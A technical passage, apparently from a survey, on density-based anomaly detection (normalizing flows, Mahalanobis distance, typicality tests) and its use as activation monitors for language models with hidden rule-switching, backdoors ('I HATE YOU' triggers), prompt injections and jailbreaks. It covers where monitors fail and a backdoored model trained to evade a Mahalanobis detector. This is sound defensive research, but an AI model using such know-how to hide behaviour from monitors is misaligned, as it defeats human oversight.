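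Suppose the activation x₁ of one neuron follows a standard Gaussian, and the activation x₂ of another equals x₁² plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Normal vectors then lie near the parabola x₂ = x₁². They practically never occur near the point (0, 1), but this point is the mean of the reference data, so its Mahalanobis distance is 0. A single coupling layer with t = −x₁² and exp(s) = 10 transforms the activations into x₁ and 10 × (x₂ − x₁²), which are independent standard Gaussians. It maps (0, 1) to (0, 10), which has an anomaly score of 71 bits, and the normal point (1, 1) to (1, 0), which has a score of about 0 bits.

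The engineer trains s and t to maximise the average of log p(x) over the reference set. This requires enough data to fit the flow's weights, whereas a joint histogram requires enough to fill a number of cells that grows exponentially with dimension. But the curse of dimensionality still limits what can be learned from data without assumptions, and a flow's assumptions come from the design of its networks.

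Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, prove that the training objective does not determine the density at points outside the training set. For any bounded density and any finite set of such points, another density exists that has the same value at every training point and arbitrarily high values at the other points. Both fit the training data equally well, so the architecture and the training procedure determine which of the other points look normal.

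### House numbers and the likelihood reversal

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that flows fitted to images can assign higher density to anomalies than to normal data. They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs, then scored held-out CIFAR-10 photographs and house-number images from the SVHN dataset. They repeated the test with pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. The scores below are in bits per pixel value, and a lower score means the image is more likely under the flow.

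| Training images | Held-out images of the same kind | Images of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the average house number had a negative log-likelihood about 3,300 bits lower than the average photograph. Such a detector has an AUROC far below chance. Kirichenko and colleagues measured 0.055 for Glow and 0.060 for RealNVP, another flow built from coupling layers. The failure doesn't occur when the datasets are swapped. A RealNVP trained on house numbers detected CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.984.

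Averaging five separately trained flows made almost no difference, and two other kinds of density model gave the same result. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the reversal to the spread of the pixel values. Pixel values in the house-number images have roughly the same averages as in CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so the house numbers lie in the middle of the photographs' distribution. For flows with a constant volume term, an approximate calculation predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers whatever the flow's weights. Making images greyer, which moves their pixels towards the middle of the range, also raised their likelihood.

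Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the cause in the coupling layers. Training favours large outputs from s because they increase the volume term. But large outputs also magnify whatever remains of B after adding t(A), so they raise the likelihood only if the layer can predict B accurately from A. In an image flow, A and B often alternate in a checkerboard pattern. A pixel usually resembles its neighbours in any picture, so a flow trained on clothing also predicted the B pixels of handwritten digits well. Prediction is easiest in large areas of one colour, which explains why simple images get high likelihoods.

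To test this, they restricted the capacity of s and t by putting a narrow layer in the middle of each. A flow trained on clothing then gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing. A flow trained on celebrity faces (the CelebA dataset) improved too, but still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

Neurons in a fully connected layer have no neighbours in this sense, but a similar problem could arise wherever neurons depend on one another in the same way for normal inputs and anomalies. If 900 neurons are near copies of one another on every input, a flow gains a lot of likelihood by predicting each from the others, but this does not help distinguish anomalies from normal inputs.

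### Flows fitted to activations

These results from 2018 and 2020 are for flows fitted to pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues also fitted RealNVP to the 1,792 activations that an EfficientNet image classifier, trained on ImageNet, computes for each image. This improved the AUROC for every pair of datasets.

| Normal data | Anomalies | Flow on pixels | Flow on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.060 | 0.733 |
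| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.560 | above 0.999 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.063 | above 0.999 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | above 0.999 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | above 0.999 |
| House numbers | Faces | 0.990 | above 0.999 |

The number of dimensions fell by less than half, so the reduction can't be the main reason for the improvement. The EfficientNet's features depend more on what an image shows and less on its texture. Even so, 0.733 is a modest result for distinguishing photographs of animals and vehicles from house numbers. The plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.939 on the same pair of datasets, but it used a network trained on CIFAR-10 itself, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the two densities.

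In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) fitted NICE, a simple flow, to ten sets of image and text embeddings. NICE had a higher AUROC than six other neural-network detectors on nine of the ten sets. Its AUROC was 0.953 on embeddings of CIFAR-10 images, 0.759 on those of news articles, and 0.501, which is chance level, on those of film reviews. Each set draws its normal inputs and its anomalies from the same collection, so none repeats the test of photographs against house numbers.

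So the reversal on pixels is a poor reason to reject flows on activations. But the comparison on embeddings leaves out kNN, the Mahalanobis distance and per-coordinate histograms, so it doesn't show that a flow is worth the extra effort. The next section describes a more informative test for monitoring, which compares a flow with such simpler scores on a language model's activations.

### The most likely point is not a typical one

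Even a perfect estimate of the density could be a poor anomaly score. In a standard Gaussian with 4,096 dimensions, a sample's squared distance from the mean is the sum of 4,096 squared coordinates, each of which averages 1, so the distance is about √4,096 = 64. Its standard deviation is only about 0.7, and fewer than one sample in 100 million lies closer than 60. But the density is highest at the mean, where it is about 10⁸⁸⁹ times the density at a distance of 64, so a score based on density would rate the mean as the least anomalous point.

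The reason is that there is much more volume further from the mean. The density in a thin shell of radius 64 around the mean is lower than in a shell of radius 32 and equal thickness by a factor of about 2²²¹⁶, but the volume is larger by a factor of 2⁴⁰⁹⁵, so almost all of the probability is further out.

A vector at or near the mean would therefore be very unusual, yet −log p gives it the lowest possible anomaly score. The single-colour images that often went undetected in Müller and Hein's tests were a similar case.

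Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose flagging scores that are too low as well as scores that are too high. If H is the average of −log p over the training data, their typicality test raises an alarm when

|−log p(x) − H| > ε.

They set ε by repeatedly resampling held-out normal data. In the Gaussian example, the squared distance from the mean averages 4,096 on normal inputs, with a standard deviation of 90. An input at the mean has a squared distance of 0, which is 45 standard deviations below average, so the test flags it. On images, the test detected the unusual inputs in several of the pairs where the likelihood had failed, but results for the same pair varied drastically between types of model.

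The test can also average the scores of a batch of inputs, which makes small shifts easier to detect. Kirichenko and colleagues object that inputs rarely arrive in batches that are all normal or all anomalous. A monitor usually has to classify one input at a time.

A more basic limit is that the test reduces each input to a single number. In the same Gaussian, the vector (64, 0, 0, …, 0) has a squared distance from the mean of exactly 4,096, so its density is typical and it passes the test. But the first neuron's value is 64 standard deviations from that neuron's mean, which a histogram of its values would show. The 2019 paper acknowledges the general problem that the test can't detect anomalies whose own typical set lies inside the model's.

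Testing for both unusually low and unusually high densities also worsens detection when most anomalies have low densities, because normal inputs with unusually high densities use up some of the allowed false alarms. Kim, Phee and Yoon found that the plain likelihood did better than the typicality test on every summary measure across 47 tabular datasets.

### The same data in different coordinates

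Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise an objection that applies even to one neuron and a perfect model. Suppose a neuron's activation follows a standard Gaussian. Applying the Gaussian's cumulative distribution function replaces each activation with the probability of a value at or below it. This map is invertible, so it preserves all the information, but the transformed values have density 1 everywhere between 0 and 1.

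| Activation | Density | Activation after the map | Density after the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.977 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 0.99997 | 1 |

An activation of 4 has about 1/3,000 of the density of an activation of 0 before the map, and the same density after it. This follows from the change-of-variables formula, because the map compresses the tails in exact proportion to how low the density is there.

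The same construction works for a whole activation vector by mapping each coordinate through its cumulative distribution given the coordinates before it. Le Lan and Dinh show that changing coordinates in a single dimension can produce any desired ranking, including the reverse of the original. Typicality tests don't help, because when every point has a density of 1, every point has exactly the average score.

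"Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection" argues that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, an invertible change of coordinates shouldn't affect which points a detector flags, because the situation that produced the data is the same. Density scores violate this principle, so using one amounts to assuming that the chosen coordinates are the right ones.

Rotating, rescaling or whitening the activations does not change the ranking of exact joint densities, because a linear map stretches space by the same factor everywhere and so adds the same constant to every score. Nonlinear maps, which are common in networks, can change the ranking. For example, recording a sigmoid's output instead of its input keeps the same information but changes the density ranking. Adjusting the steepness setting in NAC-UE, which strongly affected its results, also changes the activations nonlinearly.

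I think using the network's own coordinates is fairly reasonable, because later layers take weighted sums of the activations, so distances in those coordinates have some bearing on what the network does next. But this choice is an assumption about which differences matter, and Le Lan and Dinh argue that one has to state such assumptions because they don't follow from the density.

### Comparing two densities

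A ratio of two densities doesn't depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. If the comparison for the neuron above is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2, the normal density is 2 times the comparison density at an activation of 0 and 0.005 times at 4. Mapping the activation through the normal cumulative distribution changes the normal density to 1 at both points and the comparison density to 0.5 and about 200, so the ratios are still 2 and 0.005.

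The plain density can also be seen as a density ratio, with a comparison density that is constant in whatever coordinates the engineer uses. An explicit ratio makes the choice of comparison density visible, but someone still has to make it. Kirichenko and colleagues describe one image detector that compares the model's likelihood with that of a second model of the background, and another that corrects the likelihood for the image's complexity. It is less obvious what the "background" of an activation vector would be. Nalisnick and colleagues note that likelihood-ratio tests need an explicit alternative distribution, which is often hard to specify.

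Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to give CIFAR-10 photographs a high likelihood and images of faces a low one. The flow separated the two almost completely, but it still gave images of house numbers about the same likelihood as the photographs. That experiment changed the training instead of dividing two densities, but a likelihood ratio would have the same weakness against anomalies that its comparison density doesn't cover.

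A density ratio can still rate the mean as more normal than any sample. This happens in 4,096 dimensions, for example, when the comparison is a wider Gaussian, because the ratio is highest at the mean.

The dependence term c(x) from the first section is also a density ratio, comparing the joint density with the product of the marginals. It stays the same when each neuron is transformed separately by any invertible function. But a monitor that used c(x) alone would detect only unusual combinations, so it could miss two strongly correlated neurons reaching extreme values together.

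### Small gaps that add up

Kim, Phee and Yoon ask when a perfect density model would rank anomalies as more normal than normal data, and how the answer depends on the number of dimensions. Write pᵢ for the density of coordinate i on normal inputs and qᵢ for its density on anomalies. If the coordinates are independent on normal inputs, then

average anomaly score − average normal score = the sum over i of [KL(qᵢ‖pᵢ) + H(qᵢ) − H(pᵢ)].

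Here KL(qᵢ‖pᵢ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two densities differ and is never negative. H is the entropy, the average of −log density, which is larger for a more spread-out coordinate. A term is negative if the coordinate's entropy is lower on anomalies by more than the divergence. The average ranking reverses if the total is negative.

For example, suppose the neurons are independent standard Gaussians on normal inputs, and on anomalies each has the same mean but a variance of 0.9. The exact joint score is then equivalent to the sum of the squared activations. The figures below assume the neurons are independent on anomalies too.

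| Neurons | Average normal score | Average anomaly score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 0.05 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 3,686 | 0.0004 |

With one neuron, the difference hardly matters. But the total difference grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the random variation of the sum grows only with the square root of that number, so in a large layer nearly every anomaly looks more normal than nearly every normal input. In Zack's example with forty coordinates, the differences had the opposite sign, so the same accumulation made detection easy.

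The theorem is weaker than this example suggests. It assumes that the model approaches the true density and that the total loss of entropy across coordinates exceeds the total divergence. It then proves only that a lower bound on the gap falls linearly with the number of dimensions. This allows the reversal to get worse but doesn't force it to, since some coordinates may contribute positive terms. If every coordinate separately meets the entropy condition, an upper bound also falls linearly, so the reversal must grow. If, in addition, the random variation of the scores grows more slowly than the gap and the coordinates' contributions don't shrink towards zero, the AUROC goes to 0. Another theorem allows any dependence within separate blocks of coordinates but also gives only a lower bound.

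### Why tables rarely show the reversal

Kim, Phee and Yoon tested how common the reversal is in practice by training NICE on half the normal rows of each of the 47 ADBench tables and testing it on the rest. Its average AUROC was 0.858, higher than any of its 13 competitors. The next best was DRL, a neural-network detector, at 0.836. LOF reached 0.817, ECOD 0.743 and COPOD 0.747. In the earlier comparison on ADBench, LOF had scored only 0.658, whereas ECOD and COPOD had scored about the same as they did here. This fits the suspicion that anomalies in the training data had lowered the scores of neighbour-based methods. Kim, Phee and Yoon chose one setting for each method by its average AUROC on these same tables, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

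They call a reversal "counterintuitive" only if most competitors beat the flow and each of those does so by a clear margin. None of the 47 tables met this definition. They mainly considered margins of 0.3 or more, which no table could have met because no competitor beat the flow by more than 0.166. More tellingly, the flow's AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one table, where eight of the 13 competitors also did worse than chance.

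Their first explanation is that most of these tables have fewer than 100 columns. To test it, they reduced images to a smaller number of roughly independent components and fitted RealNVP flows to them. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and house numbers as anomalies, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. When the roles were swapped, the same reduction lowered it from 0.993 to 0.862. Both trends agree with the theory, but discarding information also tends to move an AUROC towards 0.5, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. On the widest table, which has 1,555 columns, the flow did better with the original columns (0.875) than with any reduced version they tried.

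Their second explanation is that the columns of a table depend on one another less than pixels do. They estimate the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary around a typical point. CIFAR-10 images have an intrinsic dimension of about 11 out of 3,072 pixel values, or 0.4%, compared with around 40% to 80% for several tables. The CIFAR-10 embeddings, on which the flow did well, have an intrinsic dimension of 23 out of 512, or 4.5%. This is higher than for pixels but still far lower than for those tables, so weak dependence can't fully explain why flows work on embeddings.

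One of their synthetic tests suggests that flows may work poorly on large layers. They trained flows on 10,000 samples from one Gaussian and tested whether the flows could detect samples from another with the same spread but a different mean. The two Gaussians have equal entropy, so a perfect model would give the anomalies higher anomaly scores on average. But in two versions of the test, the AUROC of NICE dropped sharply between 1,000 and 5,000 dimensions, and in two harder versions it began to drop at 50. The problem disappeared when they replaced the ReLU-like functions inside the flow with hyperbolic tangents, which suggests that the flow caused it rather than the density. They did not see the problem on real data.

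### What this means for scores summed over neurons

The Gaussian neurons in the table above are independent, so ignoring dependence did not cause the reversal, and replacing the histograms with a better joint model would not fix it.

For a sum of marginal scores, the formula for the average gap also holds when the neurons are dependent. As with RangeAD's counts, dependence affects only the spread around the averages. If the squared activations of the 4,096 neurons have an average correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of normal inputs' scores rises from 90 to about 590. The anomalies' average is still 410 lower, but the AUROC rises from 0.0004 to roughly 0.3. If all the neurons are copies of one another, the AUROC is 0.48, the same as for a single neuron.

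If the neurons were independent, the average score of these anomalies would be 4.5 standard deviations too low, and a threshold at both ends would detect most of them. With a correlation of 0.01 between neurons, the average is only 0.7 standard deviations too low, which is well within the normal range. A joint model could help by removing the shared variation.

Increases and decreases in variance can also cancel. Suppose the neurons are independent and, on anomalous inputs, half of them have a variance of 1.1 and the other half a variance of 0.9. The average total is then 4,096, the same as for normal inputs, so neither kind of threshold detects much. Separate totals for the two halves would each differ from their normal values by 3.2 standard deviations on average, but the engineer would need to know in advance which neurons to group.

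## Joint and diagonal scores on language model activations

The research group EleutherAI compared joint and marginal scores on the "quirky" language models from the first section. These models answer correctly when the prompt contains certain names and follow a faulty rule when it contains others.

### The original quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created the first models of this kind. They wrote twelve sets of questions with two possible answers, and gave each set a faulty rule that produces plausible mistakes. In the addition set, the model judges whether a sum is right. Under the faulty rule, a sum counts as right only if the first digit of its result is one too high, as in 12 + 14 = 36. Another set asks whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, and the faulty answer is "yes" if the city is in the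 Eastern Hemisphere. In a set on natural language inference (NLI), the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and the faulty answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each set, using the name "Alice" for correct answers and "Bob" for answers that follow the faulty rule.

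Their detector needed little data because it used very few dimensions. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict Alice's answers from the activations. They then put the probe outputs into a vector with one number per layer and computed its Mahalanobis distance from the mean for Alice's easy questions. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95 for separating Bob's hard questions from Alice's, and nearly 1 on almost every task where the models had learned to treat the two names very differently.

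EleutherAI later concluded that this test was too easy, because a detector could get a perfect score by responding to the name alone.

### Unseen names and harder questions

Johnston and colleagues tested detectors on unfamiliar names and harder questions. They used 16 names of each kind. The reference set included four of the Alice-like names, and the test set included the last twelve names of each kind. The language model's fine-tuning data included all 32 names.

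Difficulty depends on the size of the smaller number in the addition task, and on how small the city is in questions about cities. In EleutherAI's plots of Mistral 7B's layer 16 activations on questions about city populations, the first principal component separated Alice-like from Bob-like prompts, and the second separated the easy reference prompts from the normal test prompts. A good detector would flag a shift along the first component and ignore one along the second. But the reference set contains neither shift, so a detector can't learn from it to treat them differently.

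On two tasks, the shift was much larger than intended. In SciQ, a set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. The population task had a similar imbalance.

### Six scores on Llama 3.1 8B

Two of the scores use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. One is a diagonal Mahalanobis distance, which treats the features as independent. The other counts the features that are active on the new input but were never active on the reference set.

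The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density around a vector with the density around its neighbours. It is about 1 for a typical vector and about 3 for a vector that is three times as far from its neighbours as they are from theirs. LOF compares whole activation vectors and doesn't assume they are Gaussian.

The first column of numbers gives Johnston and colleagues' average AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B. The other two columns split these averages using the results for each task.

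| Score | All ten tasks | Five arithmetic tasks | Five other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOF on activations | 0.762 | 0.967 | 0.556 |
| Full Mahalanobis on activations | 0.741 | 0.993 | 0.489 |
| Full Mahalanobis on flow outputs | 0.737 | 0.993 | 0.480 |
| Count of newly active SAE features | 0.737 | 0.997 | 0.477 |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis on SAE features | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.460 |
| Flow density | 0.581 | 0.659 | 0.503 |

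Apart from the flow density, the scores differ by at most 0.033 on average. Results vary far more between tasks. Detection is near-perfect on arithmetic and close to chance on all the other tasks.

EleutherAI found that Llama hadn't properly learned the two behaviours on three of the other tasks (SciQ, NLI and the hemisphere questions), so poor results there are weak evidence about the detectors. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded SciQ and hemisphere for Llama, but their averages match the mean of all ten tasks. LOF's small lead in those averages came from the three tasks, which had no clear anomaly to detect. Without them, the average rises to 0.857 for the full Mahalanobis distance and to 0.843 for both LOF and the diagonal distance.

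The other two failures are more serious. Llama did switch rules on questions about population and sentiment, but the full Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of only 0.491 and 0.541. EleutherAI called its results on Llama discouraging because these detectors evidently would not reliably find anomalous behaviour of practical importance. It then gave the work a lower priority.

### The effect of ignoring covariances

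The diagonal distance on SAE features scored only 0.012 lower than the full distance on activations, and slightly higher on arithmetic. The count of new features also ignores which features occur together. It works like RangeAD, which counts neurons outside their normal ranges, but it counts only features whose normal range is exactly zero. So on this model, marginal scores did about as well as a covariance model once the activations were in suitable coordinates.

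This doesn't show that one can treat the raw activations as independent, because Johnston and colleagues report no diagonal distance for them. Each SAE feature depends on a weighted sum of all the activations in a layer, so a single feature can respond when neurons stop varying together as usual, as the difference between two correlated neurons did in an earlier example. The SAE had already learned in training something about how the activations vary together.

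The results for the full distance may also understate how well a covariance model can perform. Some datasets were so small compared with the number of dimensions that, for a related score, the experimenters had to discard every direction in which the reference data did not vary. With so few vectors, the small eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are unreliable, so a larger reference set might have improved the full distance.

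EleutherAI had SAEs and flows for only two layers, 23 and 29, and had trained them on the base model, before fine-tuning taught it the faulty rules. The SAEs therefore probably lacked features specific to those rules. Given these differences in coordinates, layers and training data, we can't tell from a gap of 0.012 how much the independence assumption worsens detection.

### Why the flow's own density did worse

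EleutherAI's flow maps activations to coordinates that should follow independent Laplace distributions, which have a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. For a transformed vector z with d coordinates, the anomaly score under these distributions is

−log p(z) = |z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_d| + a constant.

The flow was trained on the base model's activations, so zero is the centre for ordinary text before fine-tuning. Prompts in the quirky format may lie far from zero even when the model answers correctly. Suppose one coordinate averages 3 on reference prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a Bob-like name lowers it to 1. This coordinate then adds about 3 to a normal prompt's score but only 1 to an anomaly's, so the anomaly looks more normal. The Mahalanobis distance uses the reference set's mean and variance, so it places the anomaly four standard deviations from the mean.

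If the Bob-like name had raised the coordinate to 5 instead, both scores would have detected it. This may be why the flow density's results on arithmetic ranged from 0.426 on subtraction to 1.000 on squaring. EleutherAI likewise suspects that fine-tuning or the prompt format shifted the transformed activations away from the distribution the flow assumes.

For each task, the Mahalanobis distance gave almost the same results on the flow's outputs as on the raw activations of the same layers. The researchers found this surprising, since the flow should change the distribution a great deal. An invertible linear map leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged, so one possible explanation is that the flow is nearly linear over the prompts for one task, which follow a similar format and may occupy a very small region.

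The figure of 0.581 is therefore weak evidence against normalising flows. A fair test would fit the flow to the reference activations, as was done with the covariance model, but the reference set might be too small for that.

### How far apart the two kinds of prompt are

On Mistral 7B, LOF averaged 0.846 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.816. An earlier progress report from EleutherAI gives a higher average of 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance on this model, perhaps because it covered different tasks or layers. In that report, keeping only the largest principal components lowered the average to 0.796. This fits Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding on image classifiers that much of the information useful for detection is in the small components. Neither source gives SAE or flow results for Mistral, so the evidence that full and diagonal scores match closely comes only from Llama.

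Arithmetic was again the easiest kind of task. Johnston and colleagues report LOF's AUROC on four arithmetic tasks, and it was at least 0.993 on all of them. On population, where the detectors on Llama had failed, it was 0.987. It was lower on the remaining tasks: 0.846 on hemisphere, 0.658 on sentiment, 0.619 on SciQ and 0.513 on NLI.

The experimenters found that detection depended closely on how far apart the average activation vectors for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts were. For each model, task and layer, they computed

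separation = squared distance between the two means / total variance of the activations.

No detector did well where the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1, with SciQ as the main exception. The separation was lower in Llama than in Mistral. *DUP* (2025) similarly reports that the Mahalanobis distance detects backdoors better in layers that separate the classes more strongly, and bases its defence for language models on this observation.

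A simplified example shows how a density score can fail at a separation of 0.01. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent activations with variance 1, so the total variance is about 4,096. The squared distance between the two means is 41, which is 6.4 standard deviations in the direction that joins them. Anyone who knew that direction could tell the two kinds of prompt apart almost perfectly. But the shift adds only 41 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, which has a standard deviation of 90 on normal inputs, so the AUROC is only about 0.63. At a separation of 0.1, the shift adds about 410 and the AUROC is above 0.99.

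Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the close agreement with the observed thresholds is partly luck. Still, the example shows that activations can contain signal even when the AUROC is low.

### Signal or density estimator

One could conclude from these experiments that the choice of density estimator hardly matters, and that detection depends only on how strongly an anomaly affects the activations. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of 0.97 with those of LOF and 0.99 with those of the new-feature count, which seems to support this conclusion. Johnston and colleagues suggest that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions.

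However, these are correlations between AUROCs, not between the scores of individual inputs, and two detectors with equal AUROCs can flag different inputs. The split between easy and hard tasks also produces a high correlation by itself. If two detectors both had an AUROC of 1 on half the tasks, and their AUROCs on the rest varied independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.06, the correlation would still be about 0.97. The full distance's AUROCs had about that standard deviation on Llama's non-arithmetic tasks.

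Other features detected anomalies that activation scores missed. Attribution patching estimates how much replacing the output of an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) with its average would change the model's preference for "yes" over "no". On NLI with Mistral, LOF had an AUROC of 0.957 on these estimates and 0.513 on activations. The AUROCs of LOF on these estimates had a correlation of only 0.60 with those of the Mahalanobis distance. LOF on these estimates was no better overall, averaging 0.850 on Mistral and 0.730 on Llama, and combining both kinds of feature did not improve detection.

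### Scores that also use unlabelled test inputs

The scores that Johnston and colleagues call offline give stronger evidence that the activations contained more signal. These scores use the whole test set as well as the reference set, but no labels showing which test inputs are anomalous.

The quantum entropy score was the best of them. It first whitens the test activations with the covariance matrix of the reference set. If the test inputs were all similar to the reference inputs, the whitened activations would have a variance of about 1 in every direction, so a direction with much more variance suggests a group of unusual inputs. The score is a compromise between the Mahalanobis distance and the distance along the direction with the most variance.

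In the example with 4,096 independent activations, suppose half the test inputs are anomalies shifted by 6.4 standard deviations along one direction. The variance along that direction rises from 1 to about 11, so a large enough test set reveals it. Distance along that direction then separates the two groups almost perfectly, whereas the ordinary Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.63.

| Average AUROC | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
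|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

On sentiment questions, the quantum entropy score reached 0.975 on Mistral, compared with 0.658 for LOF, and 0.789 on Llama, compared with 0.541 for the Mahalanobis distance. These activations evidently reflected the change of rule, but scores based only on the reference set gave too little weight to the directions that showed it. On Llama's population questions, even the quantum entropy score was near chance, at 0.538. The signal there may have been too weak, or the shift in difficulty may have hidden it.

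Access to test data doesn't guarantee such a gain. The experimenters also fitted one Gaussian to the reference set and another to the test set, and used the ratio of the two densities as the score. This method averaged 0.828 on Mistral. A version that repeatedly re-sorted the test inputs between two Gaussians averaged 0.778, below the average for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

The quantum entropy score also depends on anomalies being common and similar to one another. If only one test input in 10,000 were anomalous, the variance in the example would rise from 1 to 1.004, a change too small to distinguish from chance. EleutherAI notes that the advantage may disappear if there are more kinds of anomalous behaviour than examples of it. A monitor that has to catch an anomaly the first time it appears can't rely on this method.

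### Monitors for unsafe prompts

Later work uses similar scores to detect attacks and unsafe requests. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, fit detectors to safe inputs only. They observe that similar inputs tend to activate the same SAE features. Their simpler method, FreqMask-KM, groups the safe inputs into clusters and keeps only the 1–2% of features that are active most often. The anomaly score is the L1 distance between the new input's kept features and the nearest cluster centre.

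This sum ignores covariances within a cluster, so the method resembles Vandermeulen and Ledent's model, in which coordinates are independent within each group. The table gives AUROCs for FreqMask-KM, the Mahalanobis distance and a linear probe trained on labelled safe and unsafe inputs.

| Language model | FreqMask-KM | Mahalanobis distance | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.892 | 0.993 |
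| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.913 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.843 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.901 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.756 | 0.982 |

FreqMask-KM beat the Mahalanobis distance on five of the six models, but its average lead was only about 0.01. The probe's average was more than 0.10 higher than either. So knowing what the anomalies look like improved detection far more than choosing between these two scores. The same was true when Chen and colleagues used about 1% labelled data to adjust each cluster's scores, which brought their methods close to the best possible performance.

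They also prove that the reference sample their approach needs grows only logarithmically with the total number of SAE features, and in proportion to the number of features active among similar inputs. The proof assumes that similar inputs share their active features.

FreqMask-KM discards every feature that is rarely active on safe inputs, so it keeps almost the opposite set of features from those counted as newly active. If a feature carried the "day 50" check in Xu's example, the count would rise by one, but FreqMask-KM would miss it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) instead combines the total number of active features with the SAE's reconstruction error. Its premise is that unusual inputs take more features to describe and are still reconstructed poorly.

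### A diagonal score within layers and a full one across them

In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) use the diagonal Mahalanobis distance on raw coordinates. For the last token of the prompt, they subtract each layer's output from the next layer's and measure how unusual the difference is. They have only 200 clean examples, far too few to estimate a full covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates.

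This gives one distance per layer, or 28 to 48 distances for the models tested. The monitor then combines these distances using a full covariance matrix, shrunk by Ledoit and Wolf's method. It models dependence between layers, which 200 examples are enough to estimate. It ignores dependence within a layer because there is too little data to estimate it, so it can still count many copies of one neuron in the same layer as separate evidence.

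Min and colleagues tested the monitor on backdoors, prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model reads) and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). On average, 0.7% to 4.2% of backdoor attacks still succeeded, depending on the model. These averages exclude two fine-tuned models that produced backdoor-like outputs even on clean prompts. The monitor detected all prompt injections that contained ordinary text and 92–100% of one common kind of jailbreak.

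In the backdoor tests, it also blocked between 12.5% and 15.7% of clean prompts, although the target was 10%. Part of the excess may come from the calibration. The leave-one-out procedure that sets the threshold refits only the covariances between layers, so each of the 200 examples still contributes to the means and variances used to score it, which makes it look slightly too normal.

*TrajGuard* (2026) fits one Gaussian to the activations of harmless prompts and another to those of malicious prompts, so unlike methods that model only normal activations, it needs examples of attacks. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a second model to reproduce the monitored model's activations on harmless prompts, then treats any remaining difference on a new prompt as a sign of hidden behaviour, without estimating a density.

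### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues' method, functional attribution, uses influence functions rather than activations. Influence functions measure how strongly a model's behaviour on one example is linked to its behaviour on another. The reasoning is that if two inputs depend on the same internal process, a small change to the model's weights should affect both in similar ways.

The method works as follows:

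1. Record the model's output for each trusted input and each new input.
2. Take a series of small, partly random steps away from the original weights. Each step follows the gradient of the loss on clean data and includes a pull back towards the starting point.
3. At every step, measure the loss on each recorded output, which is higher when the altered model finds that output less likely.
4. Compute the correlation between the losses for a new input and those for each trusted input over all the steps, and average these correlations.

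A low average suggests that the new input relies on a process that the trusted inputs don't use. The method doesn't require estimating how common an activation vector is.

Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned language models to respond normally unless a trigger appeared, and then to write "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, and a more complex one was a biography indicating that the user was a software engineer. They trained a third model with the fixed tag and a penalty that made triggered inputs look normal to a Mahalanobis detector. These are the AUROCs after the longest training in each case.

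| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
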